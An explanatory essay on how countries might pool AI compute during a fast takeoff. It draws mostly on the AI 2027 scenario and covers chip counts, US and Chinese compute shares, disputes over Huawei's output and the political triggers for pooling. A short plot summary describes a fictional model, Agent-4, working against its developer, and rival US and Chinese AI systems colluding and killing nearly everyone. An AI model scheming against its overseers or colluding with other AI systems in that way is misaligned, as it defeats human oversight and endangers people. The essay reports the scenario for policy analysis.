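# National Compute Centralization in AI Takeoff Scenarios

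## What it means for a country to pool its AI compute

Chatbots, coding agents and other modern AI systems run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. The arithmetic those chips do is called compute. The chips have many owners. In the United States, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI each run large fleets, and much of that hardware does work that has little to do with building better AI, such as choosing which videos and advertisements people see. A country pools its compute when one AI project directs chips that previously worked for many owners. Writers also call this centralization, consolidation or merger of compute.

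The idea of a country pooling its AI compute comes up mostly in forecasts of a fast takeoff, in which AI moves quickly from roughly human ability in research to far beyond it. The most detailed of these forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of the next few years. In it, the Chinese government gathers chips and researchers around a nuclear plant at Tianwan, and in one of its two endings the US president merges the leading American AI company with its rivals. Both governments are betting that one big project will outperform several smaller ones, which depends on how compute contributes to AI progress.

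### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip can compute the entries of the product in any order, so thousands of small processors can share the job. Graphics processors (GPUs) and similar AI chips split the work this way, which is why ordinary processors add little to compute totals.

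Chips differ in power, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. Nvidia's H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.5 times as many, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the background paper on chips for *AI 2027*, makes the conversion with Total Processing Performance, a rating on which the H100 scores about 15,800. It counts a chip as AI-relevant compute only if the chip scores at least 4,000 and meets a minimum score for its size, which Dean describes as anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

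Multiplying the number of chips, measured in H100e, by the speed of an H100 and the running time gives the total compute in FLOP. In *AI 2027*, a fictional US company has a network of data centres equivalent to 2.5 million H100s, and the new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days. At full speed, 2.5 million H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in that time. Real training runs get perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of a chip's rated speed, which brings the total down to about 10²⁸, in line with the scenario's figure.

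Two stocks of chips with the same H100e count may differ a good deal in practice. One reason is that the H100e is a better measure for training than for running a finished model. A model reads its parameters from memory for roughly every word it writes, so the speed of those reads (memory bandwidth) often sets the limit. Dean switches to a bandwidth measure when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run. One chip that he projects for 2027 is worth 100 H100e in arithmetic and 200 H100s in bandwidth. Another reason is that some stocks are harder to combine into one project. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a project with older and mixed chips needs more of them, which strains the network between the chips and complicates the software.

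### What a project does with it

Training runs use only part of an AI company's compute. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 40 per cent of its compute for training runs, 33 per cent for serving customers, and roughly 20 per cent for synthetic data, meaning text and solutions that existing models write and later models learn from. Another 4 per cent went to research experiments, in which staff try out new methods at smaller scale, and 1 per cent to running AI models as research assistants.

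For the last quarter of 2027, he projects that the company will divide its compute very differently, with 35 per cent going to experiments, 20 per cent to training, 6 per cent to AI researchers and only 13 per cent to customers. He labels this projection a best guess, and it depends on the rapid progress in the story. Still, his reasoning explains why anyone would want to pool compute during a takeoff.

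Suppose AI systems become good enough to do the work of research engineers. A company can then add labour by starting more copies. In March 2027 of the story, 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, and they use about 6 per cent of the company's compute. Yet the company's algorithmic research goes only four times faster, because the copies produce far more ideas than the company has chips to test them on. Dean keeps the share at 6 per cent because more AI researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model think about 50 times faster than people, but compute for experiments still limits them.

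The figure of four is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a company get more out of the same chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better methods and the other half to extra compute. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold, since chips arrive no faster than before. The multiplier is also relative to the human pace, so if a field has ten years of discoveries left at that pace, a hundredfold speed-up exhausts them in about five weeks.

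Kokotajlo and colleagues call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. It depends heavily on the claim that experiments are the bottleneck. If smarter researchers could get by with far fewer experiments, a rival with fewer chips but better ideas could keep up, and pooling would help less than it seems to.

### The national stock and the largest project

A country's national stock is all the AI-relevant compute in the country, or all that its firms control, regardless of who uses it. Project compute is what one AI developer can use for its own work. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

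Suppose Country A has 10 million H100e split evenly among five competing companies, so its largest project has 2 million. Country B has 4 million, and its government allocates 3 million of that to a single project. A has two and a half times as much compute as B, but its largest project is smaller. If A's government then pooled half the country's compute in one project, that project would have 5 million H100e, compared with 3 million for B's.

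B can do little in response. Even if it pooled all its chips, it would have only 4 million, which A can match by pooling 40 per cent of its own. Pooling is a one-off gain, and the country with the smaller stock reaches its limit first. In the end only more chips help, and the country with the larger economy or the better supplier has the advantage in getting them. Pooling is therefore attractive to B for the period before A does the same.

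The arithmetic fits in one line:

project compute = world stock × national share × pooled fraction

Here the world stock is all AI-relevant compute on Earth, the national share is one country's part of it, and the pooled fraction is the share of that national stock which the country's largest project can use. To compare the two leading projects, divide one by the other. The world stock cancels:

compute ratio = (US share × US pooled fraction) ÷ (Chinese share × Chinese pooled fraction)

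In the example, with A in place of the United States, the ratio rises from 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67, after A's merger. A pooled fraction is never zero, since even a country that does nothing has a largest company. The gain from a merger depends on how far the fraction moves, so a government gains very little by merging a market in which one firm already has most of the chips.

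In practice, a country does not pool all of its compute. For the American merger, *AI 2027* assumes that the United States has 70 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute but that only 50 per cent of the world total can easily go to one project. The other 20 per cent sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to bring up to the security standard. The pooled fraction is therefore 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71, even though in the scenario the president wants the merger and the chief executives cooperate.

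One mistake people can make when using this formula is to mix ownership with use. Dean lists chip owners and chip users separately because the leading AI companies rent so much of their compute. For example, OpenAI uses machines owned by Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic uses machines owned by Amazon. Owners and users can also be in different countries, and Dean supposes that Chinese users work on many chips in Malaysia and Singapore. If someone counts China's share by ownership but its project's compute by use, the pooled fraction could exceed 1, which is impossible. Any definition of "national" works as long as it stays the same throughout the formula.

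Chips can be pooled without being in one building, as long as they are under one authority's control. The fictional US company runs a network of campuses across the country, connected by fibre cables. Apart from a few milliseconds of delay, the campuses are assumed to work almost as if they were next door to each other. Many kinds of work can also be split between distant sites. For example, one site can train a model while another generates data for it. A government may still want all its chips in one place, mainly for security, but the formula has no term for location.

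### *AI 2027* and how its authors wrote it

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, appeared on 3 April 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is an American nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to make the text readable. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he takes no credit for the forecast itself.

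The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025) by starting from the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over, many times. According to the web edition, the story also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people take the parts of governments and companies and play out a crisis.

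The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements that make the technical argument. They cover compute, the date at which AI matches the best programmers, the speed of takeoff after that, the goals that AI systems end up with, and the theft of models and secrets. None of them is mainly about a government's decision to pool compute. The closest is Dean's section on who will hold the world's chips, which he calls uncertain but informed and largely independent of the story. That seems fair for chip production and for American firms' spending plans, since the firms had announced budgets that he could extrapolate. It is harder to accept for his projection that China will turn its compute over to a single national effort, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

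The plot follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership starts to draw the country's AI companies into a collective under DeepCent, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model. OpenBrain's systems then improve so fast that its staff can barely follow. In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a committee of people from the company and the government must vote on whether to keep using it.

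The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, the two countries' AI systems end up conspiring with each other, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, the US government merges the American projects to protect a lead that the delay has reduced, and a small group of executives and officials stays in control of AI that obeys it. China pools its compute before the split, so this happens in both endings, but the American projects merge only in the slowdown.

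### What kind of evidence a scenario is

AI 2027 says that "much of this is guesswork". It describes its forecast as less certain after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development, than before, when the forecast could extend existing trends in compute and test scores. It says that events in 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster than described. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the single most likely year in the forecast, with medians somewhat later, and Alexander suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

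A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of its steps. If six things must happen in sequence, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a one in four chance. Concrete detail makes a scenario seem more likely even though each added detail lowers its probability. AI 2027 acknowledges this but argues that writing out a single path is still useful, just as the US military games out a war over Taiwan without expecting that exact war. It reports that writing the scenario raised questions that general discussion misses.

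Writing a scenario seems to help clarify what pooling compute would involve, up to a point. Describing how a president hands one company its rivals' data centres requires specifying how many chips would move, what law would cover it and why the rivals would go along. Readers can check whether those answers fit together and whether the numbers add up. But the scenario is weak evidence that governments would do this, because the event was chosen for the story. The tabletop exercises add a little evidence, but they helped shape the story, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

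Kokotajlo's record is also some reason to take his forecasts seriously. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted training runs costing 100 million dollars and models that reason step by step in text. It also predicted American limits on chip exports to China, though he dated them to mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. He wrongly predicted a wave of AI propaganda. The export limits are the only government action among the successes his team lists, and one case is weak support for forecasts of what Beijing or Washington will do with data centres they don't own.

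Dated claims can be checked against events. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the start of China's pooling in mid-2026, which has now passed. They set the American merger for November 2027, but it happens in only one of their scenario's two endings, depending on a vote.

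## How much AI compute each country is assumed to have

An error in a country's assumed share directly changes the compute ratio. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their shares on Dean's forecast, which estimates how many AI chips the world will make and then divides them among owners and users. Dean projects that the world stock will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, a factor of about 2.25 per year.

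### The world's stock

Dean gets this rate of 2.23 by multiplying two others. Each year chips do about 1.35 times as much arithmetic per unit of area, and factories produce about 1.65 times as much chip area.

The 1.35 is a historical trend that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found in past chips. Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the R200, the standard chip of 2027 in his forecast, to perform six times as many operations a second as the H100 with about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area over three years, close to the 2.46-fold gain from growth of 1.35 times a year.

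Dean bases his estimate of chip production on the input he expects to run short first. He expects no shortage of silicon before 2028, because AI chips took at most 3 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2023. Supply is tighter for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The main suppliers expected both to grow about 1.6 times a year. Dean guesses that they will double their output each year, then divides by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. This gives growth of about 1.65 times a year, close to the suppliers' own forecast.

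| Year | New AI chips (H100e) | World stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million |

A small part of the 2027 figure depends on the scenario itself, because Dean expects AI systems to help design better chips that year. Without their help, new production would be about 55 million.

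With growth this fast, most of the world's compute at any time is new, so a country's share depends mainly on what it bought in the last year or two. If China held 12 per cent of the stock at the end of 2026 and then received no chips for a year, its share would fall below 5 per cent.

So far the world seems close to Dean's path. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world total at around 20 million H100e. Dean's table implies 24 or 25 million by then. The difference is about three months of growth, which could be a real delay or just the time sales take to reach Epoch's count.

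Growth was faster in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate. That average includes the boom that followed ChatGPT, which started from a small base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written for a separate scenario about Europe, shows growth slowing from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 today. Its projections draw heavily on Dean's, so they are a weak check on his.

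The AI Futures Project also graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on quantitative measures overall ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, but compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. The Project's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, is that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The grading covers only 2025, so it can't settle the scenario's claim about China's share in mid-2026.

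### Where China's chips come from

In mid-2026 of the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute. That is 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues account for the growth in a footnote:

| Source, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Units | H100e per unit | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 7.5 | 450,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 0.4 | 800,000 |
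| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | 1 million | 0.25 | 250,000 |

The total is consistent with Dean's forecast. His table implies a world stock of about 27 million H100e in mid-2026, and 3 million is 11 per cent of that.

At the assumed conversion rates, one smuggled GB300 adds as much compute as 19 Huawei chips, so smuggling even a small number of chips can noticeably change China's total. The compute added by legal imports depends heavily on American policy. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules, while its H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. If Washington allowed a million H200s into China instead of a million H20s, legal imports would add 1 million H100e, and China's share would rise from 11 to about 14 per cent.

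The AI Futures Project defends its view of the American export controls in *Why America Wins*, a blog post that answers readers who thought the scenario underrated China. The Project thinks the controls are poorly enforced but estimates that they still make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

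Together these figures mean that Chinese companies buy between a sixth and a seventh as much compute as American ones. If the US holds 75 per cent of the world's compute, that rate of buying would move China's share towards 12 per cent. The post puts China's share at 15 per cent in 2024 and forecasts that it will stay about the same through 2027, though by the post's own spending figures it should drift down.

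### Shares that don't match

Dean bases China's share on the compute it uses. For late 2024, he starts with the 9 per cent of world compute owned by four Chinese firms (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) and assumes China uses all of it. To cover the chips in Malaysia and Singapore, he adds half of the 9 per cent held by owners outside the US and China. This gives 13.5 per cent, which he rounds to 14.

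Dean gives China about 13 per cent for the end of 2027 in one passage and about 12 in another. Both are hard to reconcile with his ownership figures. By then the four Chinese firms own 8 per cent and the rest of the world outside the US owns 5, so the same method gives 10.5 per cent. To reach 13, Chinese users would need all of the rest of the world's chips or a good deal of rented American capacity. Dean says smuggling makes the total in China significantly higher than the four firms' share, but smuggled chips would have to come out of the same 5 per cent.

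The scenario gives China 10 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, though that may be DeepCent's share rather than the whole country's. Kokotajlo and colleagues put 5 million H100e at Tianwan that month, which they say is 60 per cent of the national compute. That implies a national total of about 8.3 million, or roughly 12 per cent of the world stock on Dean's path. They also have DeepCent using about three-quarters of the national compute, or 9 per cent of the world's.

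The American share has a similar problem. The story gives all US companies together 70 per cent in August 2027, while Dean's figures for American owners add up to 87 per cent at the end of that year. Some of the difference comes from foreign customers who rent American machines, but his figures still give the US about 76 per cent when compute is counted by who uses it. The owned share is probably the better starting point for a government that wants to merge its companies, since the government can order a firm to hand over machines that a foreign customer rents.

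Dean also gives two figures for the share of China's compute that went to developing frontier AI at the start. He puts it at 20 per cent in late 2024, or 3 per cent of the world's compute. Later he writes that the share rises from 40 per cent to 90 per cent by 2027, taking China's frontier AI work from 2 per cent of the world's compute to 12. The 40 looks like a slip, because 40 per cent of China's 13 per cent would be about 5. The difference matters for pooling because going from 20 to 90 per cent multiplies the compute behind Chinese frontier AI by 4.5, while going from 40 to 90 multiplies it by only 2.25.

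### What the measurements show

The most widely repeated measurement comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which found that the United States accounts for about 75 per cent of the total performance of more than 500 listed AI supercomputers, and China for 15 per cent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also puts the American share at around 75 per cent in 2025, with the European Union below 5 per cent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 70 per cent for the United States and 15 for China. These two papers draw on Epoch AI's data, so they add little independent support. The AI Futures Project also estimates 75 and 15 per cent, and cites the supercomputer list as agreeing.

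The list covers only a fraction of the world's chips. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity*, gives the list's totals as 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second for the US and 1.9 × 10²⁰ for China. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, that is about 900,000 and 190,000 H100e. The whole list is about 1.2 million H100e, roughly an eighth of the 10 million that Dean estimates for the same period. The 15 per cent could be quite inaccurate if Chinese and American owners disclose their clusters at different rates.

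Epoch AI's newer dataset, presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), tracks AI chips by owner. It covers the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. According to Europe 2031, these data give China 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts of power, but only about 5 per cent measured in H100 equivalents.

The two figures differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation. Together they imply that the average chip in China needs about two and a half times as much power per H100e as the average chip elsewhere. The 11.5 per cent estimate is a share of power and the 15 per cent estimate is a share of computing performance, so the figure to compare with 15 per cent is 5 per cent.

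| Estimate | Period | US | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, by owner | end of 2027 | 87% | 8% (four firms) | H100e owned |
| Dean, by user | end of 2027 | about 76% | 12–13% | H100e used |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | August 2027 | 70% | 10% | AI-relevant compute |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 to 2027 | 75% | 15% | advanced AI chips |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | 75% | 15% | performance of known clusters |
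| Epoch AI's owner data, as cited by Europe 2031 | 2026 | not given | 11.5% | power |
| Epoch AI's owner data, as cited by Europe 2031 | 2026 | not given | 5% | H100e owned |

Heavy buying by American companies in 2025 can explain only some of the drop from 15 to 5 per cent. Fifteen per cent of 10 million H100e is 1.5 million, and 5 per cent of the 20 million that existed in 2026 is 1 million. China did not lose a third of its chips in a year, so either at least one of the shares is wrong or they cover different chips. A count of owned chips leaves out machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and may miss some that smugglers brought in.

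China's own statistics are closer to the lower figure. Tao reports that the 2025 China Computing Power Conference put national AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. This is about 790,000 H100e, or around half of what the scenario gives China at that date. The research firm IDC expects China to have 2,782 exaflops by 2028, slightly less than the scenario gives it in mid-2026. The official count probably leaves out smuggled chips, and it may include chips too weak to meet Dean's threshold.

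Evidence since *AI 2027* was published suggests that it gives China too much compute, perhaps by a factor of two. If China has about 5 per cent of the world's compute, pooling all of it could give the country's leading project at most that share, plus whatever it can rent abroad. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

### The argument over Chinese chip factories

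Soon after *AI 2027* came out, some readers objected that Dean's section on chip production almost ignores China. He models TSMC in Taiwan and the big memory makers but does not estimate how many chips Chinese factories can make. A week after publication, Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips closely enough to train and run large reasoning models. The critics took this as proof that the omission mattered.

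RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, cites industry forecasts that Huawei would ship more than 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and make 5 million 910C-class chips per year by 2026. It also points to Huawei's roadmap of four new chip generations through 2028 and a Chinese supply chain for high-bandwidth memory.

The AI 2027 side replies that the forecast does include Chinese chips, but elsewhere. Dean covers domestic production in his section on who gets the compute, and the scenario's footnote includes the 2 million Huawei chips. The AI Futures Project adds that Huawei made the CloudMatrix with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. Even with those parts, the system needed about twice the silicon and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's equivalent.

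Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Without them, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, gets lower yields and worse chips. For this reason, the AI Futures Project doesn't expect China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips until the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, or the late 2030s if it becomes strict.

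The critics are right that Dean should have shown his working. The 800,000 H100e he left to a footnote is only about 5 per cent of world production over those twelve months in his table, so the omission hardly matters for the world total. But it matters in a forecast about a race between two countries, because that amount is more than a quarter of China's stock in mid-2026 and over half of that year's growth.

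Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, and most are lower than the scenario's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for 2025, with the chips spread over many developers and defect rates high. David Feith's June 2026 testimony quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce about 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026.

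Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many of these chips China made. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* explains that Huawei illegally obtained many of its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. If TSMC made more of them than analysts assume, SMIC's capacity is smaller than it looks. Ruiloba Portilla cites a RAND commentary that estimated the TSMC supply at 3 million dies in 2024. A 910C contains two dies, so the scenario's 2 million chips would need 4 million dies. The TSMC stockpile could supply at most three-quarters of those, and Huawei could use it only once.

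But the same RAND figure equates 3 million dies with 1 million H100s, which makes a two-die 910C worth about 0.67 H100e, well above the scenario's 0.4. At that rate, 2 million chips would add 1.3 million H100e instead of 800,000.

Keeping every other number in the scenario's footnote fixed shows how much this dispute could change the result. If Huawei makes only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's new compute, China's share in mid-2026 is 9 or 10 per cent. If it makes 5 million chips in the year, at the scenario's rate of 0.4 H100e each, the share is about 15 per cent. So even the most optimistic claim about Huawei leaves China far behind the US in total compute. The measured share of 5 per cent is below this range, so Huawei's output alone can't explain it. The scenario's starting stock of 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 was probably too high as well.

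### After 2027

Both sides of the argument expect China's position to improve around 2030, when it may be able to build its own advanced lithography machines and electricity may become harder to get in the US. In Europe 2031, China's share of world compute rises from around 11 per cent to around 15 per cent by 2031. This number comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, which a May 2026 draft of the same page describes as an update to Dean's forecast. The 15 per cent is a share of electrical power, so if Chinese chips still needed two and a half times as much power per H100e, China would have only about 7 per cent of the world's H100e.

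The forecast for the early 2030s has become more relevant since 2025. After grading its predictions, the AI Futures Project adjusted for an expected slowdown in compute growth. At the pace it measured, the scenario's takeoff would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of during 2027. This delay would give China up to three more years to build factories and the US the same time to tighten its export controls.

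In *Why America Wins*, the Project says that enforcement could decide whether a slight American lead in 2027 shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or grows and lasts until 2035. If China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and the US has almost 70, China would have to pool a much larger fraction of its chips than the US does, or find better methods, to nearly close the gap by 2030.

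## What makes governments pool compute in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, China is short of chips from the start, but its government doesn't act on the shortage until mid-2026. The US government doesn't act until November 2027, and does so in only one of the two endings. In both countries, someone in power would rather leave the AI companies alone and changes their mind only in response to events.

### Beijing moves first

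In China, the decision rests solely with the General Secretary of the Communist Party. He has long favoured physical manufacturing and distrusted software companies, so he has tried to avoid a big push on AI. Hawks in the Party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he gives in.

The hawks can point out that export controls and a lack of state support have left Chinese companies short of chips, and that DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that public releases make such gaps look smaller than they are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with one OpenAI had released a month before, but OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house for months. In the scenario, Beijing doesn't have to rely on public releases, because its spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years.

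China's General Secretary orders the companies to share information immediately, but at first they share only ideas while they finish their own work. Over the next year, their best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent that also shares data and chips. Other Party members want to go further and blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. The intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model, though they expect to get only one chance. Pooling is the safest of these options because China can do it with what it already has and without risking a war.

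### Washington waits

In February 2027, OpenBrain voluntarily shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. It does this because only the White House could stop the company in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider Congress and the courts too slow. The officials care most about the model's hacking ability. Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once.

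In AI 2027, someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials think it is too early. A staffer writes the president a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

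The advisers presumably mean that private companies move fast because they compete, pay well and avoid government procedure. This has some support in the story, where bureaucracy has already slowed the military's use of OpenBrain's models. But the advisers would also lose the most from nationalization, and the president seems to have no adviser without a stake in the decision.

Soon afterwards China steals Agent-2. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but it doesn't revive the memo, even though DeepCent now has OpenBrain's best model. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved much of its compute to a site cut off from outside networks.

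By August 2027 AI systems dominate OpenBrain's research, and defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless. DeepCent is only two months behind. The White House drafts a plan to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

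By then, the discussion no longer includes the argument that a government takeover would harm AI progress, and the main obstacle is possible resistance from the other companies' chief executives. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this resistance would make the plan "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggest that the government could win the executives over by bringing them into the project. China would prefer an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere because Washington would rather extend its own lead.

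### Why only one ending has a merger

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the White House worries that the AI may be working against its makers, that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. In response, the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after OpenBrain's employees protest. The committee gives officials more control over OpenBrain but doesn't give the company more chips.

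The merger follows from the committee's vote to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain therefore spends October building a weaker model than it had in September, while DeepCent keeps developing its own AI.

The president then negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, so they see some value in joining the project. They agree to support a soft nationalization, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of their compute to OpenBrain.

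In the race ending, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working. Agent-4 designs a stronger successor, and by November DeepCent has fallen from two months behind to three. The frightened General Secretary offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The White House drafted its merger plan in case the US lead was threatened, but in this ending the lead is growing. A merger would mean fighting powerful companies over compute that OpenBrain doesn't need.

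Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They probably included the US merger to explain how, in the new ending, a country could stop to work on safety without losing the race. The merger is therefore weaker evidence of what Washington would do than China's pooling is of what Beijing would do, since China pools its compute in both endings.

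### The rule and its weak points

AI 2027 implies that the side that is behind pools compute first, and the side that is ahead pools only when its lead shrinks. The table shows how far behind DeepCent is at each decision.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | China starts to pool |
| August 2027 | 2 months | The US drafts a merger plan |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | The US leaves the plan unused |
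| November 2027, slowdown ending | closing, about level by December | The US merges its companies |

The rule makes sense because pooling disrupts companies that work well and starts political fights, and the country in the lead has more to lose from both. China's leader has less to lose, partly because he never had a high opinion of software companies.

In AI 2027, when OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two, the White House writes a plan but doesn't carry it out. It acts only when OpenBrain is about to lose its lead entirely. One explanation is that the two-month lead represents more progress than the earlier six-month lead. In August 2027 OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25, so two months of its research equal about four years at the human pace. In early 2026 the multiplier was 1.5, so six months equaled only nine months at that pace.

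Washington doesn't respond to China's pooling. The American merger comes about sixteen months after the General Secretary's order. Early in 2027 OpenBrain still has twice as much compute as DeepCent, so the US can ignore what China is doing. If China had had enough compute for its pooled project to overtake OpenBrain, the American merger might have come much sooner.

In AI 2027, China may pool compute first because it is behind, or because its government can tell companies to merge, whereas the American president needs the chief executives to cooperate. The story has no case that separates these explanations, such as a United States that has fallen behind. If the political system matters more, China might pool compute even when it was ahead, and the US might fail to do so when it was behind.

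### Whether Beijing wants this race

China's decision is the part of the rule that can already be checked against events, because AI 2027 sets it in mid-2026. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine years. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of four specialists, three of whom went to Shanghai.

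Kristy Loke, one of the four, thinks Xi committed China to openness, meaning that Chinese companies are to keep sharing models, know-how and infrastructure so that others can build with them. In her view, this implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. If she is right, the hawks' argument in the scenario would be weak, because being six months behind would not justify reorganising an industry.

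Other evidence supports this. Chinese labs tend to describe artificial general intelligence as AI that can do human work, and they treat it as one long-term goal among several. The state assesses regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so they have little reason to send chips to a distant national project. Paul Triolo, another of the four, observes that Beijing usually spreads work on strategic technologies across many overlapping institutions, as in AI safety, semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology.

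The shortage of chips also seems less urgent than in the story. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around having fewer. They train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence, which has eased the shortage slightly.

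One objection to this view is that Xi's speech is weak evidence for it. He gave it a day after 29 countries founded an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and an offer of openness appeals to the developing countries it is meant for. A government preparing a secret push might well give the same speech. In AI 2027, the General Secretary is also reluctant until the hawks persuade him, so one would expect signs of reluctance until he changes his mind.

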